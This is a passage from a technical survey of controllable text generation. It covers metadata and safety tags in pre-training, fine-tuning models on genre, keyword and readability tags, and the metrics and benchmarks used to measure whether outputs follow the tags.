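Labels placed before the text helped only when they were fine-grained. The model with fine quality scores matched the ordinary model's final result after 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, and the one with fine topics needed about 80 billion. Among labels placed after the text, the most useful reduced the tokens needed by about 20%. The fine quality score did worse than the coarse one in this position, although the model learned to predict it accurately. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues suspect that predicting it took up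 too much of the model's capacity. A label at the end may help training, but a user can't put it before a prompt as a control tag, because the model has learned to produce it only after a text.

Web addresses contain several kinds of information, so the researchers also tested their parts. The opening "https://" alone gave 46.6, the site name 47.2 and the part after the site name 46.9, all below the full address's 47.7. The part after the site name made the training loss fall almost as fast as the full address, because it often contains title words that soon appear in the text. The model can lower its loss by copying these words without necessarily learning much.

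Combining labels didn't add their gains together. A model given both the address and the fine quality score learned faster at first but ended at about the level of ordinary training. The smaller gains also call for some caution, because putting the same five meaningless tokens in front of nearly every document raised the average by 0.4 points, to 47.1, while the fine quality and topic labels gave a gain of only 0.6. The model's attention to the meaningless tokens differed between good and poor documents, so it may have used them to store its own estimate of quality.

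### Learning with a label and working without one

The models trained with web addresses did better than ordinary ones when the prompt included five solved examples, but not when it included none. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, based on artificial languages in which they knew exactly what every label meant.

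They generated each training text with a context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing symbols with other symbols. It worked as follows:

1. The text began as a single symbol.
2. A rule replaced this symbol with two or three new ones, and the process repeated on every symbol for five rounds in all. A finished text therefore had between 32 and 243 symbols.
3. For each round there were two possible sets of rules, and the generator chose one of them at random for the whole text. This gave $2^5 = 32$ different grammars.
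4. The label recorded which sets the generator had chosen.

Higuchi and colleagues trained models with labels for none, one, three or all five of the rounds. In the labelled versions, half of the texts had a label and the other half had blank tokens instead. In the main test, the models had to complete a text given only its beginning and no label. The table shows the share of completed texts that were grammatical.

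| Rounds labelled in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

With a prompt of five symbols, the models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely. With longer prompts they caught up, and those trained with partial labels moved ahead by as much as seven points. The model trained with complete labels was never more than 1.4 points ahead and was slightly behind at 50 symbols. The harm with short prompts was much larger and clearer than the benefit with long ones.

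Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the model's task in two. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the continuation and $j$ a possible label. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_j p(y \mid x, j)\,p(j \mid x)$$

The factor $p(j \mid x)$ is the model's estimate of what kind of text the prompt comes from, and $p(y \mid x, j)$ is its prediction given that kind. Without labels, every training text trains the model on both. When a text comes with its label, $j$ is given, so the text doesn't train the model to infer it.

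Suppose an unlabelled opening comes from either a horror story or a comedy, and the next word is "footprints" with probability 0.08 in horror and 0.001 in comedy. A model that gives horror a 90% chance assigns "footprints" a probability of about 0.072. A model that can't tell the two genres apart and gives horror a 50% chance assigns it about 0.041, and is more likely to continue the text as comedy. A genre tag removes the need to guess. Without a tag, a longer opening contains more clues, so even a model with little practice can recognise the genre.

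To check this, Higuchi and colleagues used simple classifiers to try to predict the label from the models' internal states. After five symbols, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five labelled rounds, but could do better on the model trained without labels. After 50 to 100 symbols, this difference had mostly disappeared.

The explanation fits less well with the finding that, when measured without labels, all the models predicted the next symbol equally well on average, even early in the text. If some models were worse at recognising the grammar after five symbols, their early predictions should have been worse too. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that these models make up for worse inference by using the inferred label better. Differences too small to affect the average loss may also add up over a long completion, because a single wrong symbol makes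 the whole text ungrammatical.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's study of real web pages agrees with the study of artificial data about long prompts. With short prompts, their model trained with web addresses showed no gain, but also nothing like the drop from 81% to zero seen with artificial data. This may be because even one sentence of English usually contains a good deal of information about its source.

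### Metadata in a large model: Step 3.5 Flash

These experiments used small models, but the Chinese company StepFun has also used labelled pre-training for a model with 196 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active for any one token. *Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun team, 2026) describes a readable line of metadata in front of each training example. The line gives the content type (such as code, book, paper or web page), language, domain and source.

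For roughly the first 3.8 trillion of 17.2 trillion training tokens, the model had to predict the metadata as well as the text. After that, the metadata stayed in the input but no longer counted toward the loss. With $M$ for the metadata and $x$ for the text, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = -\log p(M) - \log p(x \mid M)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\log p(x \mid M)$$

The second formula is the first without the term for predicting the label. Since the label comes before the text, that term mostly teaches the model how common each label is and which labels occur together. The StepFun team dropped it because they reasoned that the model had probably learned to use the metadata by then, so training could concentrate on the text. Gao and colleagues had left the label out of the loss from the start because including it slightly lowered scores in early trials.

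The StepFun team cites the earlier research on data efficiency as its motivation but reports no comparison with a model trained without metadata. Step 3.5 Flash is therefore evidence that developers consider the method worth using at full scale, but we can't tell from its benchmark scores how much the labels contributed.

### Labels for quality and safety

A label can also record how good or how safe a text is. Training works the same way, but an automatic scorer assigns the tag. In an early example, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues scored every sentence in the training data for toxicity. They put a "good" token before each sentence whose score passed a set threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. To generate text, they started the model with the "good" token. Tagging each sentence worked much better than tagging whole documents.

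The model had 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Across 4,096 generated samples, its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary training. The same classifier assigned the tags and scored the results, so the model may partly have learned that classifier's blind spots. Tagging toxic text instead of deleting it lets the model learn language and facts from that text while also learning to keep it separate from the rest.

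Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used a tag that the model predicts rather than one the user types. They inserted a special token into harmful passages in the training data to mark potentially unsafe content. During generation, the decoder follows several candidate continuations at once and drops those after which the model assigns the token a high probability.

With this method, the share of harmful requests that succeeded against a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. But the researchers also filtered the data, rewrote harmful pages with explanations of the dangers, and added examples of refusals and moral lessons, so the drop is little evidence of what the tag does alone.

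In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked when this material should enter training. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. Some received the safety material from the start, others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training, and a last group trained on safe text throughout. In harmful passages, the marker had a 5% chance of appearing at each token position, so a 400-token passage contained about 20 markers.

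The best time to start depended on how the model generated text. When the decoder used the marker to avoid harmful continuations, starting early was safest. Sam and colleagues also found that starting early made safe and harmful texts easier to tell apart in the model's internal states. With ordinary decoding, starting after 20% or 60% of pre-training often gave the safest models before any fine-tuning, and training on safe text alone gave the least safe. After fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, starting at 0% or 20% worked better with ordinary decoding.

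Introducing the safety material early did not visibly reduce ability. The average on seven standard tests was 37.2% with the material from the start, 36.7% and 35.6% with the later starts, and 36.1% with safe text only. However, a later start also means less training with the material. Starting at 60% leaves 240 billion tokens of such training instead of 600 billion. The advantage of an early start for marker-based decoding could therefore come from the amount of training with the marker rather than from its timing.

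## Teaching an existing model genre and keyword tags by fine-tuning

Few people who want their own tag can afford to pre-train a model for it. Fine-tuning an existing model takes only a few thousand to a few hundred thousand tagged texts. These don't have to be written specially, because a program can take ordinary text, work out which tags fit it, and add them at the start. For example, it can put the tag "horror" in front of an existing horror story.

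### From a raw paragraph to a training example

Suppose the raw material is this paragraph from an invented novel:

> The ferry had stopped running years ago, yet its bell rang at midnight. Marta took the lantern down to the jetty. The rope was wet.

The preparation takes four steps:

1. Look up the genre. The library catalogue lists the novel under "Ghost stories", and a hand-written table translates that heading into "horror".
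2. Extract the keywords. A program discards words such as "the" and "its" and draws three of the rest at random, here "jetty", "bell" and "lantern".
3. Write both fields in front of the paragraph in a fixed format.
4. Record which tokens the training loss will count.

| Finished training string | Counts toward the loss? |
|---|---|
| Genre: horror | No |
| Keywords: jetty, bell, lantern | No |
| Text: | No |
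| The ferry had stopped running years ago, yet its bell rang at midnight. Marta took the lantern down to the jetty. The rope was wet. | Yes |
| A marker for the end of the text | Yes |

As in MeCo, the tag stays out of the loss. A user later types the first three lines, and the model supplies the rest.

The model learns to use a tag only where the tag improves its predictions. Suppose it gives "bell" a probability of 0.002 when it ignores the keyword list and 0.2 when it uses the list. Using the list then lowers the loss on that word from 6.2 to 1.6, so training strongly favors using it. A genre tag makes smaller changes to the probabilities of many words. Raising "wet" from 0.02 to 0.03, for instance, lowers the loss on that word by only 0.4. If the rest of the input already makes the genre obvious, the tag barely lowers the loss, and training does little to teach the model to use it.

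A length tag had almost no effect in *CTRLsum* (He, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020). They fine-tuned BART, a model with about 400 million parameters, to summarise articles with a code for one of five lengths in front. The correlation between requested and actual length was −0.02 for news articles and 0.00 for scientific papers. They suggest that a strong summariser can already predict a suitable length from the article, so the code adds little. Summary length did vary with the number of keywords in the input, with correlations of 0.53 for news articles and 0.48 for scientific papers.

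### A writing aid trained on 313 novels

Duval, Lamson and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking Writer's Block*, used the recipe to build a tool for novelists who are stuck. The writer chooses a genre, a length and some names, and the model proposes a paragraph to go between two existing ones. Duval and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. Their texts came from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books. From 500 books they kept 313 English novels, which they cut into paragraphs of 400 to 1,700 characters. Each training example had the following parts, in this order:

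| Part | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Next paragraph | The novel |
| Summary or keywords | One of four summarising programs, picked at random |
| Genre | Project Gutenberg's subject tags, through a hand-made mapping |
| Names of people, places, organisations and other things | A name-recognition model |
| Size: small, medium or large | The character count |
| Previous paragraph | The novel |
| Paragraph to predict | The novel |

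New separator tokens marked the start of each part, and only the last part counted toward the loss. GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens at once, so the researchers shortened longer examples by trimming the two neighbouring paragraphs at the ends farthest from the paragraph between them. The previous paragraph got two thirds of the available space.

Training ran for ten epochs (passes through the data) of 134,000 examples each. The whole project, including preliminary experiments, cost about USD 150. The loss had not settled by the end, though Duval and colleagues thought fewer epochs might have been enough.

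Duval and colleagues tested the model on unseen novels by counting how many of the requested names and keywords appeared in its paragraphs. The fine-tuned model used clearly more of both than plain GPT-2, which could not use the prefix even when given all of it. The gain was larger for names than for keywords. One likely reason is that every training example included the names, while only about a quarter included keywords, which were one of four kinds of summary. The results were published as histograms without an average rate, so it is hard to say how often a given name or keyword appeared.

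In one of their published samples, the model missed most of the request. The request was for a passage from Robert Louis Stevenson's novel *Catriona* and included the keywords "face", "glenure" and "murder" and six names. The generated paragraph contained "murderer" and "Scotland" but none of the other keywords or names.

Duval and colleagues did not measure whether the paragraphs matched the requested genre. The model may have learned little from the genre tag, because the paragraphs before and after the gap usually reveal the novel's genre. In a second sample, the tag was "Science-Fiction" and the passage came from H. G. Wells's story of a man who wakes in a future London. The output began with a sentence copied almost word for word from the summary. It then mentioned an afternoon train and a cable office, but nothing a reader would recognise as science fiction.

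### Film plots and the best of ten

In *VScript*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2022) did measure genre. They fine-tuned a larger GPT-2 on 42,306 film plots from Wikipedia, each preceded by a plain sentence such as "This is a crime plot." Users could choose crime, science fiction, war or romance and type the opening words. Other models then expanded the plot into a film script.

An automatic classifier labeled 63.5% of the plots as the requested genre. Ji and colleagues then trained a second classifier and used it to choose the best of ten plots for each request. This raised the figure to 95.5%.

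If each plot had an independent 63.5% chance of success, ten failures in a row would occur only about once in 24,000 requests. The remaining 4.5% therefore need another explanation. Some opening words may lead the model to write nearly all ten plots in a different genre, or the classifier that chose the plots may have labeled some of them differently from the one that scored them. Choosing among ten plots also takes ten times as much computation for generation and doesn't make the model any more likely to follow the tag.

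Human annotators compared VScript's finished scripts with those of a GPT-2 that Ji and colleagues had fine-tuned directly on film scripts, without a plot stage. They thought VScript's scripts matched the genre better in 95% of comparisons. The comparison tested the whole system, so we can't tell from it how much the tag contributed.

### The recipe applied to instruction-tuned models

GPT-2 had no instruction tuning. *Taming CATS* (Hubarava and Gao, 2026) applied much the same method to ten instruction-tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The task was to simplify texts, and the tags were numbers.

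One tag set the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, as in "FKGL=4.0". This formula uses sentence length and syllables per word to estimate the US school grade needed to read a text. Two other tags used different readability formulas, and the last two set the output's length relative to the source, one in words and the other in characters. Hubarava and Gao trained a separate model for each tag. None of the tags specified a genre, topic or keyword, because a simplified text should keep the subject matter of its source.

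The value in each training tag came from the reference simplification. The user's message explained the tag in words, and the tag itself stood at the start of the model's answer. The training texts came from four collections. SimPA covers public administration, Med-EASI medicine, WikiLarge encyclopedia articles and Newsela news. The table shows the average error of the Qwen model with 8 billion parameters:

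| Collection | Error in grade level | Error in length ratio (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| SimPA | 1.03 | 0.04 |
| WikiLarge | 2.24 | 0.12 |
| Med-EASI | 2.34 | 0.19 |
| Newsela | 2.35 | 0.27 |

The small length errors are weak evidence that the models followed the tag. In the first three collections, the simplified sentences are usually about as long as the originals, so a model that ignored the tag and kept the length roughly the same would also score well. Hubarava and Gao conclude that the models learned to control reading level but mostly failed to learn compression, because the training pairs varied too little in length. As with the length code in *CTRLsum*, the tag gave the model little information that it could not predict without it.

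Fine-tuning did not always help with reading level either. It cut the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average error on SimPA from 6.46 grades to 2.18, but raised the 1-billion-parameter model's error on WikiLarge from 3.66 to 4.25. Larger models were not reliably better. On SimPA, the smallest Qwen model had an error of 1.22 and the largest 1.06.

A model can also change a readability score without making a text much easier to read. One medical sentence scored 20.1 on the Automated Readability Index, another formula that estimates grade level, and the target was 15.2. The smallest Llama model lowered the score to 11.8 by splitting the sentence in two and replacing "paresthesias" with "numbness", but it kept nearly all of the difficult wording.

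Other recent systems use tags closer to genre and keywords. *Versatile Framework for Song Generation with Prompt-based Control* (2025) describes LyricBand, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes lyrics from a theme, emotion, genre, style and keywords. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted these fields from existing songs to make the training data.

In *TaleFrame*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to break 9,851 short stories down into characters, events, relationships and an outline. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories from these fields. To test the fields, they retrained the model with one type missing each time and had GPT-4o rate the stories on seven aspects of quality. Removing a field type never lowered a rating by more than 0.11 on a five-point scale. This is weak evidence about control, since a story can be good without following its fields,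 and they did not count how often requested characters or events appeared.

The TaleFrame data also shows that an automatically tagged collection can lack variety. Of the 9,851 stories, 9,453 were positive in mood and 383 were neutral. Only 15 were negative, which would leave very few examples for training a tag for sad stories.

### New tokens or plain words

A developer can write a tag in ordinary words or add a new token to the vocabulary for it. A new token keeps the tag short, and the model won't confuse it with the text. But its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, usually starts out random, so the token has no meaning until the model is trained on it.

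*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared an English label for reckless behaviour with an invented token whose embedding had already been trained. It placed each one before requests to the original models, which had not yet been fine-tuned. The English label raised the log odds of a reckless answer over its matched alternative by 4 to 14, which multiplies the odds by 55 to more than a million. The invented token raised the log odds by only 0.6 to 1.6 on a Qwen model and not at all on Gemma, a Google model. On a third model, OLMo, every one-word prompt had a similar effect, even "thing". In most cases, then, the English label already produced much of the effect that a new token would need fine-tuning to produce.

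New tokens can also make training less stable. In *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), randomly initialised tokens for marking chat turns, reasoning and tool calls caused no trouble in the smaller of two models but destabilised the larger one. The developers solved this by starting each token from the average embedding of the word pieces in its name and, for the first 100 training steps, adjusting only the model's input and output token representations. *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable* (2026), which describes a model that corrects its own code while writing it, similarly starts each new token from a weighted average of the word embeddings from a plain-language description of its function.

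In *Controlling keywords and their positions in text generation*, Sasazawa, Morishita and colleagues (2023) added new tokens for a keyword's position in the text and for the text's length. Because the embeddings of these tokens started from random values, the researchers trained them at 50 times the learning rate of the other parameters. *PEER* (2022), a model for collaborative writing, uses ordinary text for its tags instead of new tokens. Each tag is a name, an equals sign and a value, so "contains=lantern" would request the word "lantern".

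For genre tags, plain words are usually better than new tokens, since the model already associates "horror" with a kind of text. If a label were as misleading as CTRL's "Legal", though, fine-tuning would have to work against the word's existing meaning. A new token makes more sense for a tag with no short name, such as "between 20% and 30% of the way through".

### Field order and missing fields

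When all the fields come before the text, the model can use any of them regardless of their order. Duval and colleagues considered the order unimportant, except that the previous paragraph had to come last so that GPT-2 could continue from it. Order mattered more for Grover, because Zellers and colleagues wanted it to generate any missing field, including headlines and author names. Five fields can be arranged in 120 orders. Instead of training on all of them, the researchers randomly split each article's fields into two groups and kept a standard order within each group, which left at most 32 arrangements to learn.

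The order of keywords in a list affects the output only if that order was meaningful in the training data. He et al. listed keywords in the order in which they appeared in the article. The summaries often used a different order, and the model often didn't follow the order of the list. A user who wants the bell to ring before Marta takes the lantern can't count on listing "bell" before "lantern" to achieve this.

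Users also leave fields empty, so developers drop fields at random during training, as with Grover. Sasazawa and colleagues left out the length 10% of the time and each keyword's position 10% of the time. In preliminary tests, one model trained this way did about as well as separate models for each combination of fields.

Dropping each field independently at a 10% rate produces few examples with most fields missing. With three fields, 72.9% of examples keep all three, but only 0.9% have the genre alone and 0.1% have no fields. Zellers and colleagues also dropped individual fields at a 10% rate when training Grover, so nearly all of its training examples without metadata came from a separate rule that dropped every field at once. A developer who expects many users to supply only a genre needs a similar rule that drops every field except the genre.

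Dropping keywords can also keep a model from relying too heavily on the list. The lists in *CTRLsum* contained most of the summary's content words, and a model trained on the full lists rarely used words of its own. *CTRLsum* therefore removed some keywords at random during training, so that the model would also look for important information missing from the list.

### Wrong genre labels

Genre tags taken from a catalogue apply to a whole book, but a training example may be a single paragraph. A cheerful dinner in a ghost story gets the tag "horror" because of what happens later. Converting catalogue headings into genre tags can also introduce errors. Duval and colleagues' sample from *Catriona*, an adventure novel, was tagged "biography, history".

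Such errors limit what fine-tuning can achieve. If a fifth of the paragraphs tagged "horror" don't read as horror, a model that reproduces the training data perfectly will also write something other than horror a fifth of the time when given that tag.

A language model can label each text separately, but its labels also need checking. *A Comparative Study of LLM Prompting and Fine-Tuning for Cross-genre Authorship Attribution* (2025) used a 70-billion-parameter model to assign genres to Chinese song lyrics. In early attempts, the model gave every song in the sample several genres, which made the labels useless for telling songs apart. The researchers rewrote the prompt to favour a single genre. Hand-checking also showed that a Chinese prompt gave more accurate labels than an English one. They tested the labelling on 10 of 1,000 songs, too few to show how well it works for rare genres.

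Gendron and colleagues used automatic rules to label most of their training sentences with one of six levels of English. On texts that experts had labelled, the rules gave the right level 66% of the time. After fine-tuning, their seven models produced the requested level in 19% to 26% of outputs, compared with 14% to 19% before and about 17% for guessing. For six combinations of emotional tone, the models produced the requested one in 21% to 48% of outputs after fine-tuning and 19% to 23% before. The rules also scored the level of the outputs, so a model could have scored well by learning them, mistakes included. Wrong labels alone therefore don't explain the low figures for level.

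Stricter filtering may not help either. Hubarava and Gao removed the 10% to 30% of training pairs in which the supposedly simpler text was no simpler by one of their formulas. On all three filtered collections, the error in grade level rose for both Qwen models they tested. It rose from 1.03 to 2.57 for the 8-billion-parameter model on SimPA. They suspect that filtering removed useful variety or left too little data. But they also filtered the test sets, which may have made the test harder by removing texts that needed no change.

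### Keywords that come from the answer

A less obvious weakness of automatic extraction is that each keyword list comes from a text that already contains all the words. "Jetty", "bell" and "lantern" fit together because someone wrote a paragraph with them. A user might ask for "jetty", "stapler" and "parliament", and the model must invent a situation that connects them.

A small model can omit requested keywords even when they come from real texts. Sasazawa and colleagues fine-tuned a 120-million-parameter GPT-2 on 78,528 short stories, with one to three keywords taken from each, and tested it on keywords from stories it had not seen. When given one keyword, the model included it in 53.0% of outputs. It included both keywords in 22.9% of outputs when given two, and all of them in 9.2% when given three. The model was small and dates from before instruction tuning became common, but the test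 favoured it because each set of keywords came from an existing story.

Sasazawa and colleagues tested unnatural keyword positions by taking a keyword from a real text and asking the model to place it either at its original position or at a random one. With random positions, the share of one-sentence news summaries that had the keyword in the requested position fell from 64.1% to 43.1%. For stories, it fell from 29.1% to 23.8%, while the share that contained the keyword anywhere hardly changed. They did not test keywords invented by users.

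Models can more easily follow requests that differ from the original text when the input contains relevant material. Junxian He and colleagues requested summaries about each person, place or organisation named in an article, whether or not the human summary mentioned it. The requested name appeared in 94.8% of the summaries, compared with 29.0% of those from a model without keywords. The article supplied information about each name, whereas a story model would have to invent it.

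The way a developer picks training keywords also affects how the model uses them. If the training lists contain only the most important words, the model may learn to treat every keyword as the topic. In an example from *Keywords and Instances* (2022), a model had to rephrase a question about losing belly fat. It kept to the subject when given automatically extracted keywords, but produced a question about one-off exercise when given the randomly chosen keyword "disposable". Drawing training keywords at random from the whole text, as Sasazawa and colleagues did, also trains the model on minor details. A user who enters "lantern" may then be more likely to get a story that includes a lantern but isn't about lanterns.

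## How adherence to a tag is measured

A program can score adherence to a keyword tag, but the score depends on what counts as a match and how the program adds up the matches.

### Counting keywords

Suppose a test contains $N$ requests. Request $i$ lists the keywords $K_i$, and the model writes the text $y_i$ in response. Let $m(w, y)$ be 1 if keyword $w$ counts as present in text $y$, and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers commonly report three measures:

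$$\text{any-keyword rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{w \in K_i} m(w, y_i)$$

$$\text{keyword coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|K_i|}\sum_{w \in K_i} m(w, y_i)$$

$$\text{all-keywords rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{w \in K_i} m(w, y_i)$$

The any-keyword rate is the share of outputs that contain at least one requested keyword. Keyword coverage is the average share of the requested keywords that appear in each output. The all-keywords rate is the share of outputs that contain all of them.

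The value of $m$ depends on the matching rule. Exact matching accepts only the word as listed. Lemma matching reduces each word to its dictionary form, or lemma, so it also accepts "lanterns" for "lantern". Chen and Wan (2023) define the task similarly in *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models*, requiring at least one inflected form of each keyword. A plain string search accepts the letters anywhere, even inside another word.

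As an invented example, suppose the keywords are "lantern", "ferry", "receipt" and "bell", and the model writes:

> The ferryman bellowed at them to hurry. Marta held up both lanterns while her brother looked for the receipt.

| Matching rule | Keywords found | At least one? | Coverage | All four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact word | receipt | Yes | 25% | No |
| Lemma | receipt, lantern | Yes | 50% | No |
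| Plain string search | receipt, lantern, ferry, bell | Yes | 100% | Yes |

Finding "bell" in "bellowed" is plainly a mistake. "Ferryman" is less clear-cut, since a reader might feel that the ferry is in the story.

Coverage can be much higher than the all-keywords rate. When Chen and Wan asked a 7-billion-parameter Falcon model for sentences with given keywords, its coverage was 87.3%, but only 55.3% of the sentences contained every keyword. For GPT-4, the figures were 99.3% and 97.3%.

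### Judging topic and genre

For a graded condition, the usual measure is control effectiveness, the share of outputs that a judge thinks have the requested property. With $J$ classifiers as judges, the average is

$$\text{CE} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f_j(y_i) = c_i\right]$$

Here $c_i$ is the requested label, $f_j(y_i)$ is the label that classifier $j$ gives the output, and the bracket equals 1 when the two match. Human judges can also label the texts, or choose which of two texts better fits the request. Many researchers now use a large language model as the judge and compare some of its judgments with people's.

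An LLM judge agrees with people more often on some properties than on others. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts on 100 generated texts with the consensus of two annotators. The verdicts matched the consensus on 99% of the texts for sentiment, 97% for topic, 89% for formality and 73% for fluency. The annotators saw Claude's verdict before marking whether they agreed with it, which may have influenced them.

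High agreement also means little when nearly every text gets the same label. In that study, the two people agreed with each other on sentiment 98% of the time, yet their score on Cohen's kappa was close to zero. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two people each apply the same label to a random 99% of texts without reading them, they will agree about 98% of the time.

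Genre is also harder for people to judge. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people labelled stories for genre, style, tone and aspects of quality. Across all labels, they agreed with one another 91.6% of the time, and a model judge agreed with them 89.9% of the time. On genre, style and tone, people agreed with one another less than they did on quality, and the model matched the combined human verdict slightly more often than individuals matched each other. Combining verdicts removes some of each person's quirks, so this doesn't show that the model is a better judge than a person.

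### Scoring fluency and diversity

A model can follow a tag and still write badly, so researchers usually report fluency and diversity beside control. For fluency, they often run the output through a separate language model $M$ and calculate perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\ln p_M(y)\right)$$

Lower is better, but an unusual word raises perplexity even when it is correct, which is a problem when someone has requested that word. The syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR) partly corrects for this:

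$$\text{SLOR}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\left(\ln p_M(y) - \ln p_u(y)\right)$$

The term $p_u(y)$ is the product of the tokens' probabilities without context. A rare keyword lowers both terms, so it lowers the score less. A higher SLOR is better.

Distinct-$n$ measures diversity by dividing the number of different $n$-word sequences by the total number. "The rope was wet, the rope was wet" has eight words, four of them different, so its Distinct-1 is 50%. The score tends to fall as a collection grows, because common words repeat, so it is a fair comparison only between collections of similar size.

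### Twelve systems on the same prompts

Published scores for control methods usually come from different prompts and classifiers. Lorandi and Belz tried to remove these differences in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*. They searched a large archive of language-technology papers in September 2023 and found 44 on controlling sentiment, topic or keywords. Only ten had usable public code and models. They dropped two whose topics didn't match the others', then added two well-known systems from elsewhere and two instruction-tuned models, for a total of twelve.

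The prompts were 5,000 neutral openings from web pages, 1,571 story openings, 625 captions and the 35 short openings used to test PPLM. Each system wrote three texts for every pairing of opening and requested value, one per random seed. Lorandi and Belz kept each system's original settings and weighted the results by the number of prompts, so the web openings account for 69% of the weight in most scores. BOLT, a method that adjusts token scores during decoding, took almost five minutes per text with keywords, so they ran the keyword test on only the 35 short openings.

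For topic, the judges were three classifiers trained on AG News, a collection of news articles labelled World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. All three were about 94% to 95% accurate on AG News itself. The table gives their average for each system, with the lowest and highest of the three scores:

| System | Topic control | Range over classifiers | Topics it had a label for |
|---|---|---|---|
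| Prior CTG | 84.3% | 80.2–87.0% | All four |
| GeDi | 84.0% | 80.7–85.8% | All four |
| PPLM | 72.1% | 65.9–81.9% | Science/Technology |
| CAT-PAW | 62.0% | 55.2–72.6% | Science/Technology |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 53.4% | 46.9–56.7% | All four |
| Falcon 40B | 42.4% | 37.0–45.7% | All four |
| CTRL | 40.6% | 38.9–42.2% | All except World |

Prior CTG steers GPT-2 with learned vectors placed before the input. GeDi and CAT-PAW change the token probabilities during decoding, while PPLM adjusts GPT-2's internal activations toward a topic. LLaMA-2 and Falcon received ordinary requests, sometimes with two examples. Adding the examples generally lowered their topic scores.

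The last column shows that the systems were not tested on the same labels. PPLM and CAT-PAW had labels only for Science/Technology, the topic on which every system did best. For CTRL, Lorandi and Belz replaced "Sports" with "Fitness" and "Business" with "Finance" and "Legal". Those are codes for Reddit forums, so a text could match its code perfectly and still not resemble sports or business news. CTRL's low score may therefore be due as much to the replacement labels as to CTRL itself.

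Apart from Prior CTG and GeDi, the systems did worst on World and Business. Those two had the same four labels as the judges, while LLaMA-2 was asked for a text "with a World topic", which doesn't clearly mean international news in ordinary English.

The choice of classifier also changed how the methods ranked. One topic classifier scored PPLM at 81.9%, ahead of both leaders, while another scored it at 65.9%. For sentiment, two classifiers scored GeDi higher than Prior CTG, but the third scored GeDi at 81.0% and Prior CTG at 92.3%. This third classifier came from Prior CTG's developers. It also failed to recognize 27% of the positive texts in a set of human-written reviews, so it may have rejected some GeDi outputs that had the right sentiment. Averaging the three classifiers' scores puts Prior CTG slightly ahead, at 92.6% to GeDi's 91.2%, while a majority vote puts GeDi ahead, at 97.4% to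 92.4%.

The fluency measures disagreed as well. In the topic test, GeDi had a much better (lower) perplexity than Falcon, 112 to 3,278, but Falcon had the better SLOR, 12.2 to 11.5. CTRL had the best SLOR, 15.0, although only 8.5% of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 63% to 89% for the others. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it can have a high SLOR. CTRL's outputs could also be much longer than the others', which lowers Distinct-$n$. Sample size affects it too. BOLT's Distinct-1 was 7.9% for sentiment on all the prompts and 40.5% for keywords on the 35 short ones.

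The study is recent, but all of its systems date from 2023 or earlier, so its ranking does not cover newer ones. Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised methods beat general-purpose models, whereas Ashok and Póczos found the opposite on most of their tasks. A benchmark of restaurant reviews gives yet another order. *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) lists the benchmark's published scores for versions of these methods built on the same GPT-2 model. Across four properties, in combinations absent from training, CTRL averaged 65.3%, Prior CTG 52.3% and PPLM 40.6%, while guessing would average about 42.5%. CTRL looks much better when its codes name the properties that the test measures.

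### Partial success and combined conditions

Lorandi and Belz asked for four keywords at a time, such as "meteor", "planet", "satellite" and "astronaut". Their overall keyword score averages four figures: the any-keyword rate, the all-keywords rate and two versions of lemma coverage, which differ slightly in how they find word forms. The table includes one of these versions:

| System | At least one (exact) | All four (exact) | Lemma coverage | Overall score |
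|---|---|---|---|---|
| C BART | 100% | 100% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| BOLT (35 prompts) | 99.0% | 26.7% | 64.7% | 64.1% |
| Falcon 40B | 70.3% | 27.9% | 49.7% | 50.0% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 76.2% | 22.7% | 48.8% | 49.5% |

BOLT scored 64.1% overall, even though nearly three quarters of its texts lacked at least one keyword in its exact form. Including the any-keyword rate raises the average, because it can never be lower than coverage or the all-keywords rate under the same matching rule. A system that always used exactly one of the four words would score 37.5% overall, the average of 100%, 0%, 25% and 25%, without ever completing a request.

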